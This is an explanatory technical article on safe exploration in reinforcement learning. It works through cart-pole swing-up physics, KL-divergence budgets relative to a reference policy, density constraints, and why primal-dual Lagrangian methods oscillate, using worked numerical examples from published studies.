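To estimate the entropy, Wolf and colleagues fit a mixture of 16 bell curves to the visited states. This gives a density d(s), which they multiply by the probability π(a|s) that the policy picks action a in state s. The entropy then splits into two parts:

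$$\mathcal{H}(\lambda) = \mathcal{H}(d) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s))\big].$$

The first part measures how widely the policy spreads over states, and the second measures how random its pushes are. An agent that leaves the cart at rest is perfectly safe but earns almost nothing on the first part, because the pole hangs still. Pushing at random easily earns the second part but is a poor way to reach new states.

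### How a moving cart lifts the pole

*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025), which uses a similar swing-up task, gives the pole's angular acceleration as

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g \sin\theta - \ddot x \cos\theta}{l},$$

where θ is the angle from upright, l is the pole's length, g is gravity and $\ddot x$ is the cart's acceleration. The cart's speed does not appear in the equation. A cart that glides along at a steady 3 metres per second has no more effect on the pole than a parked one. To turn the pole the agent has to keep speeding the cart up or slowing it down, and on a rail of limited length it can't do either in the same direction for long.

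The factor cos θ makes timing important. The cart has the most influence when the pole is vertical and none when it is horizontal. The sign changes above the horizontal, so a push that helped the pole rise now slows it down. As with pushing a child on a swing, small pushes add up if they are well timed and cancel out if they aren't.

### A worked example

Suppose the pole is a 1-metre pendulum with all its weight at the tip. A small swing from one side to the other takes about one second. The agent accelerates the cart at a constant rate a during one swing and at −a during the next.

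While the cart accelerates, the pole behaves as if gravity had tilted by the angle

$$\delta = \arctan(a/g).$$

While the cart accelerates, the pole swings around a direction tilted by an angle δ from the vertical, the same tilt passengers feel in a bus that pulls away. If the pole starts at rest at an angle A on the side opposite the tilt, it swings equally far past the tilted direction and stops at A + 2δ on the other side. The agent then reverses the push, the tilt changes sides, and the next half-swing adds another 2δ. A pole that starts hanging straight down reaches upright once these gains add up to 180 degrees.

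The track this takes depends on how far the cart moves before it turns round. If a half-swing lasts T seconds, the cart's velocity runs from −aT/2 to aT/2 and back, and the cart moves to and fro over a distance of

$$\frac{aT^2}{4}.$$

The table uses g = 9.81 and T = 1 for the track. Its last column instead uses the true duration of each half-swing, which gets longer as the pole swings higher.

| Acceleration a (m/s²) | Gain per half-swing | Half-swings to upright | Track at T = 1 | Time to upright |
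|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6° | 16 | 0.25 m | 21 s |
| 2 | 23.0° | 8 | 0.5 m | 11 s |
| 4 | 44.4° | 5 | 1 m | 5 s |
| 8 | 78.4° | 3 | 2 m | 2.5 s |

An agent that accelerates the cart gently, at 2 m/s², gets the pole upright about a second after the 10-second episode has ended. Accelerating harder leaves plenty of time but takes four times as much track.

The track column also understates the track needed, because a half-swing that nearly reaches the top can take two seconds or more, and the distance grows with the square of the time. For the longest half-swings at 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the formula gives between 2.8 and 3.5 metres. These all fit within the permitted 4-metre range, but only if the cart's movement stays centred.

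The example leaves out friction, the pole's pull on the cart and any delay in the motor. If the pole's weight were spread evenly along its length, each swing would take about 18 per cent less time, which would reduce the 11 seconds to about 9. The agent's strategy could also be better. If it reversed its push whenever the pole passed the horizontal, as well as at the end of each half-swing, it would need six half-swings instead of eight at 2 m/s², and two instead of three at 8 m/s².

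### How badly timed pushes use up the track

The example assumes that the cart is already moving steadily back and forth, but in SafeCartpole it starts nearly at rest. If the agent accelerates it at 2 m/s² throughout the first half-swing and brakes throughout the second, the cart travels 1 metre in each and stops at 2.0, exactly on the limit, with six half-swings still to go. Although these pushes are perfectly timed for the pole, they make the cart drift steadily in one direction, and the next pair would take it to 4.0.

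The remedy is to make the first push half as long, so that later pushes carry the cart back and forth over the same stretch. The shorter push swings the pole less, so the agent has to accept a slower start because of a position limit that it may not reach until seconds later. At 8 m/s² the mistake shows up sooner, since a cart accelerating from the centre passes 2.0 after 0.7 seconds, before the pole has finished its first half-swing.

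Random pushing does even worse. If the agent picks an independent random acceleration between −10 and 10 m/s² at every step, the cart is typically 2 metres from its starting point after about 3.3 seconds, while the pole swings less than 20 degrees to either side. After 10 seconds the cart would typically be more than 10 metres away on an endless rail, and the pole would still swing only about 33 degrees to either side. (These are root-mean-square figures for the same idealised pendulum.) The cart drifts because nothing pulls it back to the middle, so each random change in its velocity persists, whereas gravity keeps pulling the pole back towards hanging. An untrained agent is therefore likely to be penalised for leaving the range long before it reaches any of the states that would make the movement worthwhile.

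Early in training, larger movements bring more cost and only a little more entropy, so a policy can improve its score by moving less. This is a bad solution because the large gain comes only after a series of coordinated pushes, and moving less doesn't lead the policy to them.

Agents that ignore the limits show the same pattern. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that these agents broke the limits on position, acceleration and pole speed more often while the cart swung back and forth. A higher count of these breaches doesn't necessarily mean a worse controller, since it partly reflects how much of the episode the agent spent getting the pole up.

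### Which states the agent can safely visit

The position limit also restricts the cart's speed. A cart moving outwards at speed v needs a distance v²/2b to stop, where b is its strongest braking. To stay inside the range it must satisfy

$$|x| + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le 2.0.$$

*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* uses a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole and a maximum force of 10 N, which gives b of about 9 m/s². With these values, the cart can safely pass the centre at up to 6 m/s. The highest safe outward speed falls to 4.2 m/s at 1 m from the centre and 1.3 m/s at 1.9 m.

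*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* calls a state *viable* if some policy can, with high probability, keep the system safe from there for a chosen length of time. A state in which the cart is moving outwards too fast to satisfy the inequality isn't viable. Entropy is measured over positions and velocities together, and the agent cannot safely cover every combination of the two within the permitted range. It can visit the outer part of the rail only when it is moving slowly or heading back towards the centre.

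The agent has to learn this boundary from experience, and it learns most from states where a mistake would lead to a breach. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* makes the agent avoid both failures and states where its model of the system is unreliable, so the area in which it may move starts small and grows as it collects data. SafeCartpole places no such restriction on the agent during training.

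### Is a range of ±2.0 really tight?

Work on planning suggests that the positional bounds, which Wolf and colleagues describe as tight, are not tight for a controller that knows the equations of motion. *Constrained Sampling-based Trajectory Optimization using Stochastic Approximation* (2019) plans a swing-up for a half-metre pole with the cart confined to ±0.34 metres and its speed limited to 1.17 metres per second. The formulas from the worked example suggest that this is feasible. If we again use the timing of small swings, a half-swing of that pole takes about 0.7 seconds, so the speed limit allows an acceleration of roughly 3.3 m/s². That acceleration would raise the pole in five half-swings over about 0.4 metres of track.

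Another planner, in *State Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control Using LSTMs* (2021), had to swing up a half-metre pole while keeping the cart's position within ±1.5 metres and its velocity within ±2.5 metres per second. Without the constraints, the cart went well beyond both limits, but with them, all its trajectories stayed inside. The task and motor strength were the same in both cases, so the unconstrained controller exceeded the limits because its objective didn't penalize doing so, not because the task required it.

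Both planners knew where the pole should end up and how the system would respond to a push. An agent in SafeCartpole knows neither, so it has to discover from the entropy of the states it visits that the pole can go up and that raising it is worthwhile. This discovery makes the benchmark difficult much more than the width of the cart's range does.

### What the trained agents did

Wolf and colleagues trained agents with their own penalty method, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the squared excess cost from the objective. They compared it with a tuned primal-dual baseline, which adjusts the weight on cost during training. Both methods used the same kind of policy network, the same amount of data and five random seeds. The comparison covers the last 500 training rounds of each run, or 2,500 saved policies per method.

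| Share of the saved policies | Penalty method | Primal-dual baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pole swung up for more than 1 step | 87.23% | 59.47% |
| Pole swung up for more than 60 steps | 86.11% | 41.64% |
| Violation at most 0.1 | 96.89% | 70.03% |
| Violation at most 0.01 | 94.49% | 53.33% |

Sixty steps are 0.6 seconds, or 6 per cent of an episode, so the second row doesn't require the agent to balance the pole. But it separates the methods more clearly than the first row. Almost every penalty-method policy that got the pole up also passed the 60-step mark, while nearly a third of the baseline policies that got it up did not.

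A cart that never moves has no violation, so the rows on swing-up and violation need reading together. The table doesn't give the share of policies that met both conditions, but its percentages bound it. For the penalty method, at least 80.6 per cent of policies must have combined more than 60 steps of swing-up with a violation of at most 0.01. For the baseline, the share could be between zero and 41.64 per cent. The penalty method therefore met both conditions at least about twice as often.

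The 2,500 policies come from only five runs, each supplying a fifth of the total. Policies saved in successive rounds of the same run are nearly identical, so the effective sample is smaller than 2,500. The 14 per cent of penalty-method policies without a sustained swing-up could have come from one run that mostly failed or from brief lapses in all five. Terminal entropy also varied a lot. In tests with four penalty strengths, the averages were between 787 and 826, but the standard deviations were all above 210.

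The violation figures are not distances either, so a violation of 0.01 doesn't mean one centimetre. For at least one penalty strength, Wolf and colleagues report an average final constraint value of −13.72. The cost defined above can't be negative, so they must have either subtracted a budget of at least 13.72 or measured something else. They probably used the signed value |x| − 2.0, which they say they also log to make their plots more expressive. Even that can't average less than −2 per step, so the figures must be on some other scale. If the percentages in the table are also based on signed values, time near the centre could offset time outside the range, and 94.49 per cent would overstate how many policies kept to the limit. The comparison between the methods would be less affected, because both are measured the same way.

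### From swing-up to the edge of the range

In the saved policies from the early rounds, the agent's pushes were erratic and it mostly learned to get the pole up. Around round 1,000 the entropy jumped. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning mirror-image movements, which let it cover far more states. The entropy then dipped slightly while the policy learned to combine these movements with the swing-up.

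Between rounds 1,000 and 2,500 the agent settled on *bang-bang control*, pushing as hard as possible one way and then the other. Wolf and colleagues regard this as the best way to raise the pole, especially since nothing in their task penalises strong pushes. The ordinary swing-up reward does, by up to a fifth of each step's reward in mjlab's version. The agent's pushes also became less random over time, presumably because in the states it could reach, it gained more from precise pushes than it lost in entropy.

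Late in training, the cart moved close to the limit. As the worked example shows, a harder push raises the pole sooner but needs more track, so an agent that uses most of the permitted range has the most time left for states with the pole raised. Discounting strengthens the incentive to raise the pole quickly, because everything after the first 2.5 seconds carries only about 8 per cent of the weight in the occupancy measure. The states reached by a careful five-second swing-up would therefore count for almost nothing.

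The final policy got the pole into the upper half of its circle and moved almost symmetrically over the episode. It also reduced earlier policies' tiny breach of the limit at the very end of the episode, where discounting gives the cost almost no weight.

A policy that runs the cart right up to the limit satisfies the objective, since a cart at 1.99 is penalized no more than one at 0. On a real rail, that policy would leave no margin for a sticky wheel or a slightly inaccurate position sensor. An engineer who wanted a margin would have to set the simulator's limit further in than the machine's.

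### Where the rail ends

A position limit can only affect an agent if the rail extends beyond it. In mjlab's cart-pole model, which follows the Control Suite's reward, the rail has stops at ±1.8 metres, so a limit of ±2.0 metres would hardly ever matter. An agent could drive the cart into a stop at full speed and still have a cost of zero.

Wolf and colleagues list a slider position limit of [−2.0, 2.0] among their settings, which could mean either the safety limit or the ends of the rail. Their rail is very likely longer than that, because nearly half of the baseline's late policies had a violation above 0.01, and neither the cost nor the signed value can be positive unless the cart has passed 2.0. MuJoCo's stops give slightly when hit hard, so a fast cart might overshoot a little, but that is unlikely to explain breaches on this scale. Anyone who rebuilds the task from another version of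 the cart and pole should check the stops first, because every policy would appear safe on a short rail.

### Goals near the edge of a track

In a different cart-pole experiment, described in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained agents to move a cart to randomly chosen positions on a track while keeping the pole upright. If the cart left the range of ±2.4 metres or the pole tilted more than 0.41 radians (about 23 degrees), this counted as a mistake and the episode ended. The goals lay between −2.16 and 2.16 metres, and the cart had to get within 5 centimetres of them.

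Their method uses two policies. The researchers first train a safety policy for 2 million steps in a simulator, where it can start from any state. It learns to bring the cart and pole back to a calm, nearly upright state. A second policy then learns to reach the goals, and the safety policy takes over whenever it estimates that recovery would take too long, which in the main setting means more than 70 steps. It hands back control when the estimate falls below 30.

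Over 12 runs of 500,000 steps each, the agents made at most 27 mistakes per run, and none in some runs. They reached about 70 per cent of their goals. A standard method that did not account for safety reached about 98 per cent but made far more mistakes. The count of 27 covers only the second phase, so it excludes any mistakes the safety policy made while learning.

A map of the results shows that the success rate was lower when the starting position or the goal was near the end of the track. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain that the safety policy tends to keep the cart away from goals near the bounds, and that if the cart starts too close to a bound, the safety policy stays in control most of the time.

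This caution is partly reasonable because of how balancing works. For the cart to brake without dropping the pole, the pole must lean away from the direction of travel, and the cart can only produce this lean by first speeding up. A cart approaching the end of the track therefore has to accelerate towards the bound before it can stop, and with a goal at 2.16 it has only 24 centimetres to spare.

Agents in SafeCartpole learned to use the edge of the range, while agents in the goal-reaching task learned to avoid it. The tasks differ in several ways, including whether the pole starts hanging or nearly upright, but much of the contrast is probably due to how they treat a breach of the limit. In SafeCartpole, a small breach brings a small penalty, and using the outer part of the range makes the swing-up faster. In the goal-reaching task, exceeding the limit by a millimetre ends the episode, and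 a separate policy whose objective does not include the goal determines how close to the limit the agent can go.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues shifted this balance by changing when the safety policy took over and handed back control. When it took over at 30 steps instead of 70, none of the runs had any mistakes, but the agents reached very few goals. When it both took over and handed back control at 70 steps, they reached more goals but made many more mistakes. The compromise, taking over at 70 and handing back at 30, still led to some mistakes, all of which happened while the safety policy was already in control. It had taken over too late to save the pole or stop the cart. The number of mistakes also depended heavily on which pre-trained safety policy the researchers used. One of the four led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst led to more than 25.

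## PointMass: why a limit on visited states makes exploration hard

SafeCartpole penalizes the agent for leaving a set stretch of rail, but PointMass has no such boundary. The agent moves a dot in a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1 in each direction. Every 0.02 seconds, for 20 seconds, it receives the dot's two coordinates and chooses a push along each axis. As in SafeCartpole, its only aim is to maximize the entropy of its states and actions.

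The limit comes from a second policy. Wolf and colleagues first trained a *reference policy* to bring the dot to the centre. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm whose policies keep some randomness in their actions. The exploring agent may then depart from the reference only up to a budget $R_{\max}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\lambda^{\pi}\,\|\,\lambda^{\mathrm{ref}}) \le R_{\max},$$

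where the two λ's are the occupancy measures of the explorer and the reference. Nothing in this formula marks any part of the square as dangerous. The agent may go anywhere, provided that its visits and pushes as a whole stay similar enough to those of the reference. The budget therefore limits departure from familiar behaviour and does not forbid a region.

The limit may also not account for speed, because Wolf and colleagues describe the dot's state by its position alone. If the dot keeps its momentum, crossing the centre slowly counts as visiting the same state as crossing it quickly.

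### What a budget buys in a square of four cells

Suppose the square has only four cells and there are no pushes. The reference spends 97 per cent of its time in the first cell and 1 per cent in each of the others. The explorer spends less time in the first cell and divides the rest equally among the other three.

| Time in first cell | Time in each other cell | Entropy | Divergence from reference |
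|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 0.17 | 0 |
| 90% | 3.3% | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.39 | 2.08 |

In the third row, the first cell contributes 0.7 log(0.7/0.97), or −0.23, and each of the others contributes 0.1 log(0.1/0.01), or 0.23. The total is 0.46.

Each row has the highest entropy possible at its divergence, so the table also shows how a divergence budget caps exploration. With a budget of 0.46, the explorer can't exceed an entropy of 0.94, about two thirds of the maximum. Increasing the budget from 0 to 0.05 raises the cap by 0.27, but increasing it from 1.08 to 2.08 raises the cap by only 0.14. Any budget above 2.08 has no effect, because the explorer can already visit every state equally often within a budget of 2.08.

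One can also split the divergence into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\lambda\,\|\,\lambda^{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\mathcal{H}(\lambda) - \sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\log\lambda^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a).$$

The first part of the divergence falls as the explorer spreads out, while the second rises when the explorer visits cells the reference seldom visits. Spreading out therefore doesn't push the divergence to its limit by itself. If the reference already visited all four cells evenly, the best explorer would have a divergence of zero. Exploration is hard in PointMass because the reference always heads for the same spot.

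Very different policies can have the same divergence. An agent that spends 77 per cent of its time in the first cell, 21 per cent in the second and 1 per cent in each of the others also has a divergence of 0.46. If the second cell were a pit, a budget of 0.46 would allow both this agent and the one in the third row, which spends 10 per cent of its time there.

### Budgets of 2, 20 and 200

Wolf and colleagues trained explorers with budgets of 2, 20 and 200. To compare coverage, they started the dot from 30 positions and mapped how often each policy visited each part of the square. The reference's visits bunch near the centre, and the explorers' visits become more uniform as the budget grows. A second set of pictures compares each policy's pushes from eight starting positions with the reference's pushes at the same places. The explorers' pushes differ more from the reference's as the budget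 grows, as one would expect, since an agent that always pushes towards the centre can't cover the edges.

The only evidence for PointMass is these pictures. Wolf and colleagues give no final entropies or divergences for it, and no comparison with the primal-dual baseline like the one for SafeCartpole. The pictures show that a looser budget brings wider coverage, but not how much of its budget each explorer used or whether a budget of 200 restricted the explorer at all.

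In the four-cell square a budget of 200 would be absurdly large. A continuous square leaves room for much larger divergences, partly because the budget covers pushes as well as places:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\lambda^{\pi}\|\lambda^{\mathrm{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\|d^{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s))\big].$$

Here d is the share of time spent in each state. Suppose that at one position the reference's pushes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the explorer's follow the same curve shifted by 1 unit. The divergence between the two is 50. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.3 instead, it is under 6. The same budget can be strict or generous depending on how random the reference's pushes are, so the numbers 2, 20 and 200 mean little to anyone who trains a different reference.

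As in SafeCartpole, discounting weakens the limit late in the episode. The second half carries less than 1 per cent of the weight, so an explorer can imitate the reference early and depart from it later while using little of its budget. However, these later departures also add little to its entropy.

### Estimating where the dot goes

In a continuous square the dot almost never returns to exactly the same position, so there are almost no repeat visits to count. One could divide the square into cells and count visits to each, but the number of cells multiplies with every extra coordinate. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) instead fits a smooth probability density to the visited states by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the density that makes the observed states most probable. In tests on grids where agents learn from demonstrations,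 counting worked fairly well with 100 possible states, but the fitted density did much better with 1,000 and 10,000.

Wolf and colleagues use this method in both tasks. For PointMass they fit one mixture of 16 bell curves (Gaussians) to the explorer's states and another to the reference's. The estimated divergence is then a weighted average over the explorer's steps:

$$\hat D = \sum_i w_i\big(\log\hat\lambda^{\pi}(s_i,a_i) - \log\hat\lambda^{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i,a_i)\big),$$

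where the weights $w_i$ discount later steps and add up to 1.

A bell curve never reaches zero, so this estimate is finite even when the explorer goes where the reference has never been. But the estimate then depends on the far tail of the reference's fitted curve, where there are hardly any data. Suppose a single round bell curve describes the reference's positions, and the explorer covers the whole square evenly. The divergence in positions is about 29 if the curve has a standard deviation of 0.10, but about 19 if the standard deviation is 0.12. With a budget of 20, that small change in the fit would determine whether the same explorer is feasible.

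Barakat and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error. If the density has m parameters and the agent supplies n independent samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\|\hat\lambda - \lambda\|_1 \le 6\sqrt{\frac{12\,m\,\log(2\lceil B_\omega B_L n\rceil/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the total absolute difference between the estimated and the true occupancy, and the two B's depend on the family of densities. The bound is attractive because it doesn't grow with the number of states. But it assumes that the true occupancy belongs to the family, which nobody can check for a mixture of 16 bell curves.

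The bound is too loose to help at the scale of PointMass. Sixteen bell curves in two dimensions have at least 79 parameters, and a training round has 16,384 steps. At 95 per cent confidence, these numbers put the right side of the bound above 2.7 whatever the B's are, but the total absolute difference between two distributions is at most 2. The actual error may well be small, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

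Even a small absolute error can change whether an explorer counts as feasible. Suppose the fit for the four-cell reference gives each rare cell 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The total absolute error is 0.054, but the divergence of an explorer that visits all four cells equally rises from 2.08 to 3.80. With a budget of 3, that explorer would wrongly fail. Overestimating the rare cells could let an infeasible explorer pass.

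Compliance in PointMass can't be measured by counting steps outside a range, because the limit is on the KL divergence between two densities. Anyone who reports that a policy meets the limit should therefore fit the densities several times, using different numbers of bell curves and new episodes, and report how much the estimate varies.

### Caps on individual states

A more direct way to limit visits is to give every state its own cap. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require

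$$\rho_{\min}(s) \le \rho^{\pi}(s) \le \rho_{\max}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $\rho^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to s. This is the state's occupancy without the factor (1 − γ). An upper cap of zero forbids a state altogether. In the four-cell square, a cap equivalent to 5 per cent of the time in the second cell would rule out the agent that spends 21 per cent there, however closely it resembled the reference elsewhere.

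An ordinary cost budget is a special case of a limit on density, because expected cost is a weighted sum of densities. Expressing density limits as cost budgets is harder. A cost of 1 for visiting a state can cap that state's density, but capping every state this way requires a separate cost and budget for each, and a continuous space has infinitely many states. Qin and colleagues instead give each state an adjustable penalty and interpolate the penalties between sampled states. They estimate the density by placing a small bump on every visited state and adding up the bumps.

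In one experiment by Qin and colleagues, electric vehicles drive through a map of Manhattan with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. The vehicles should rarely run low on energy, but they also shouldn't crowd the stations. These demands conflict because charging for longer makes a vehicle less likely to run low but more likely to add to the crowding. All the methods kept enough energy in the vehicles, but only the one with density caps kept the stations within their limits. It also earned the highest reward. The three established methods in the comparison used cost thresholds that the researchers had converted from the density caps, and this conversion may partly explain why those methods exceeded the limits.

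Another experiment sets minimum limits as well as maximum ones. A simulated drone sprays pesticide at a constant rate over a field with five regions, each of which needs a different amount. The amount a region receives depends on how long the drone spends above it, so the drone can spend too little time there as well as too much. The density method treated the largest share of the field correctly and took the fewest steps to finish. In a third experiment, a motor had to follow a changing target speed without spending much time at high temperatures, and the method earned the most reward while respecting the limit. Qin and colleagues also tested the method on five standard tasks with ordinary safety costs, where it generally earned more reward than the other methods within the same limits.

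The caps apply to averages over many episodes. The vehicle experiment adds up 2,000 episodes of one vehicle each and treats them as 2,000 vehicles. A station that is within its cap on average could therefore have a long queue at one moment and be empty at another. A KL budget has the same weakness because an occupancy measure doesn't record the order of visits. Qin and colleagues acknowledge occasional breaches early in training.

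### Exploring under a cost budget

Caps on density require someone to decide how often the agent should visit each place. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, take a simpler route and keep an ordinary cost. Their method, constrained entropy maximisation, looks for the policy with the highest entropy over visited states whose expected total cost over T steps is at most d:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathcal{H}(\rho^{\pi}_T) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d.$$

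This is closer to SafeCartpole than to PointMass, with two changes. First, the entropy covers states but not actions, so the agent gains nothing from random pushes unless they take it somewhere new. Second, there is no discounting. Yang and Spaan give the example of an electric car, where energy used late in a trip drains the battery as much as energy used early. For stability, they still compute the direction of each policy update from discounted costs, but they adjust the weight on safety according to the undiscounted total.

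Yang and Spaan also estimate the entropy without fitting a density. They measure the distance from each visited state to its k-th nearest other visited state. Long distances mean the visits are spread out and the entropy is high. The choice of k still matters, and they tuned it by hand.

The experiments test the method on five tasks, with ten random seeds each. The simplest task, BasicNav, is a flat area with a hazard in the middle. In two others, a mountain car must not go too far left, and a cart with a pole must stay in a set region. The last two tasks come from Safety Gym and have 36 and 56 state variables. Every unsafe step has a cost of 1.

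MEPOL, which explores without any limit, reached high entropy on every task but broke the cost limits. Of two versions of SAC with a safety limit, one maximised only the randomness of its actions, and the other also received a bonus for reaching states far from earlier ones. Both became safe and explored more on the mountain car and cart-pole, but neither learned to explore BasicNav or the two Safety Gym tasks. Only constrained entropy maximisation explored widely and kept costs within the budget on all five tasks.

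BasicNav nearly reverses the layout of PointMass, because its hazard is in the centre, where the PointMass reference policy goes. Using that reference in BasicNav with a tight KL budget would keep the explorer in the hazard. A cost on the hazard would push the explorer out, but someone would first have to know the hazard was there. A reference is most useful when nobody can specify what is dangerous but a policy with a good record already exists.

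### When staying near a reference is safe

A KL budget does give some protection if the reference rarely enters the dangerous region. Let q be the share of its time that the reference spends there, and x the explorer's share. Treating all states as simply inside or outside the region can't increase the divergence, so any explorer within its budget satisfies

$$x\log\frac{x}{q} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-q} \le R_{\max}.$$

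If the reference spends 0.1 per cent of its time in danger and the budget is 0.05, the explorer can spend at most about 2.3 per cent of its time there. If the reference spends 1 per cent and the budget is 2, the smallest in the PointMass experiment, the explorer can spend up to 58 per cent. A budget of 20 sets no limit unless the reference's share is below about two in a billion. Budgets of this size don't rule out the worst policies, though the way the dot moves may.

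It also matters whether the budget measures distance in actions or in occupancy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the two as ways to keep an agent close to a base policy, the reference, when the agent learns from an imperfect reward and may exploit its flaws. In one task, the agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the imperfect reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

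The median results over five seeds, in thousands of points of true reward, were:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Imperfect reward, no limit | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −48.9 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, and a designer without access to the true reward couldn't choose it that way. They still support the decision in PointMass to limit occupancy as well as pushes.

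Laidlaw and colleagues also prove when closeness helps. Suppose the imperfect reward has a positive correlation r with the true one over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Then for any policy that visits only such states and actions,

$$\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{true}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{imperfect}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{imperfect}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

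Each Δ is the policy's gain over the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² also measures how much the two occupancies differ. It grows with their ratio, whereas the KL divergence grows with the ratio's logarithm, so χ² rises more sharply when an agent concentrates on a place the base policy seldom visits. In the four-cell square, the agent that spends 10 per cent of its time in each rare cell has a χ² of 2.5, and the one that spends 21 per cent in the pit has a χ² of 4.0, though their KL divergences are equal. The theorem compares the new policy only with the base policy, so it offers no protection if the base policy is itself dangerous.

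A good policy can also differ from the reference as much as a bad one does. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies on four small grids: a safe but limited one, one that exploits a faulty reward, and one trained on the true reward. It tests whether any weight on closeness to the safe policy would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. With closeness measured by KL divergence, no weight did so on two of the grids for any of ten seeds. On the other two, the success rate depended on how the agents chose their actions, ranging from 0 to 40 per cent on one and from 50 to 100 per cent on the other.

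One of the grids where every seed failed is a tomato-watering task. In a version of the same task, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a KL penalty on occupancy raised the true reward from 5.86 to 6.86. These results are compatible because a penalty can lead to a policy somewhat better than the reference without making the best policy score highest. A KL budget may similarly permit modest improvements on a narrow reference while ruling out large ones.

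Yang and Spaan tested what happens when the reference is unsafe or too narrow by using three exploration policies to guide agents learning the two Safety Gym tasks. With the unlimited explorer as guide, agents earned high rewards quickly but were hardly safer than agents that learned from scratch. With an overcautious guide, they were safe but earned less than agents with no guide. The guide from constrained entropy maximisation led to high rewards and kept costs within the limit. The comparison somewhat favours the safe guides, because they could also take over when the learner began to act unsafely. Yang and Spaan switched this function off for the unsafe guide.

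*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes a guide that learns in a controlled environment where breaches do no harm. While the new agent is still unreliable, it stays close to the guide, whose influence fades as training goes on. PointMass keeps its budget fixed throughout, so even an explorer that had learned to move safely everywhere would still have to resemble a policy that heads for the centre.

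## How learning algorithms handle the limits

A policy-gradient learner estimates how a small change in each network weight would affect the return, then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise it. When the policy is near a cost limit, this update often pushes it over. Learning algorithms counter this in four main ways. Some multiply the cost by an adjustable factor and subtract it from the return, while others subtract a penalty for exceeding the limit. Some allow only updates that should keep the policy within the limit, and others correct each action before it reaches the motor.

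In the formulas below, θ stands for the network's weights, $J_R(\theta)$ for the expected return, $J_C(\theta)$ for the expected cost and V for the budget.

### Primal-dual methods and why they oscillate

A primal-dual method alternates between two updates:

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \nu + a\,(J_C(\theta) - V)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + b\,\nabla_\theta\big(J_R(\theta) - \nu J_C(\theta)\big).$$

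Here ν is the weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier), and a and b are step sizes. The weight usually starts at zero, rises while the policy's cost is above the limit, and falls while the cost is below it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend this approach as a first choice for large neural networks. In their two timing tests, it took only about 5 and 2 per cent longer than training with a fixed weight.

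The trouble is that the price responds to breaches after they happen. Suppose a cart may spend 25 steps per episode outside its range, and each step outside earns one extra point of return. At a price of 1, the gain and the price cancel. Let x be the number of steps outside, and let the step sizes be a = 0.05 and b = 20. Each round then sets ν to ν + 0.05(x − 25), and afterwards x to x + 20(1 − ν). Starting from x = 35 and a price of zero, the run goes like this:

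| Round | Price ν | Steps outside x | Over or under budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35 | +10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45 | +20 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 35 | +10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 15 | −10 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5 | −20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 15 | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | 35 | +10 |

Round 6 is identical to round 0, so the cycle repeats forever. In round 2 the penalty is already too high, but the policy is still over the limit, so the penalty rises again and the policy overshoots in the other direction. Halving both step sizes slows the cycle but leaves the swings about as large.

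Over a full cycle the average is exactly 25 steps outside, which meets the budget, even though half of the policies break it. A guarantee for the average over training has the form

$$\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(J_C(\theta_k) - V\big)\Big]_+ \le \varepsilon,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Because the bracket is outside the sum, rounds under budget cancel rounds over it, and the left side is zero in this run. With the bracket inside the sum, it would be 6.7.

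One remedy is to make the price depend on the present excess as well as on the accumulated one. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, give the update for the PID Lagrangian method, which borrows its form from industrial controllers:

$$\nu = \max(0,\ K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D \partial).$$

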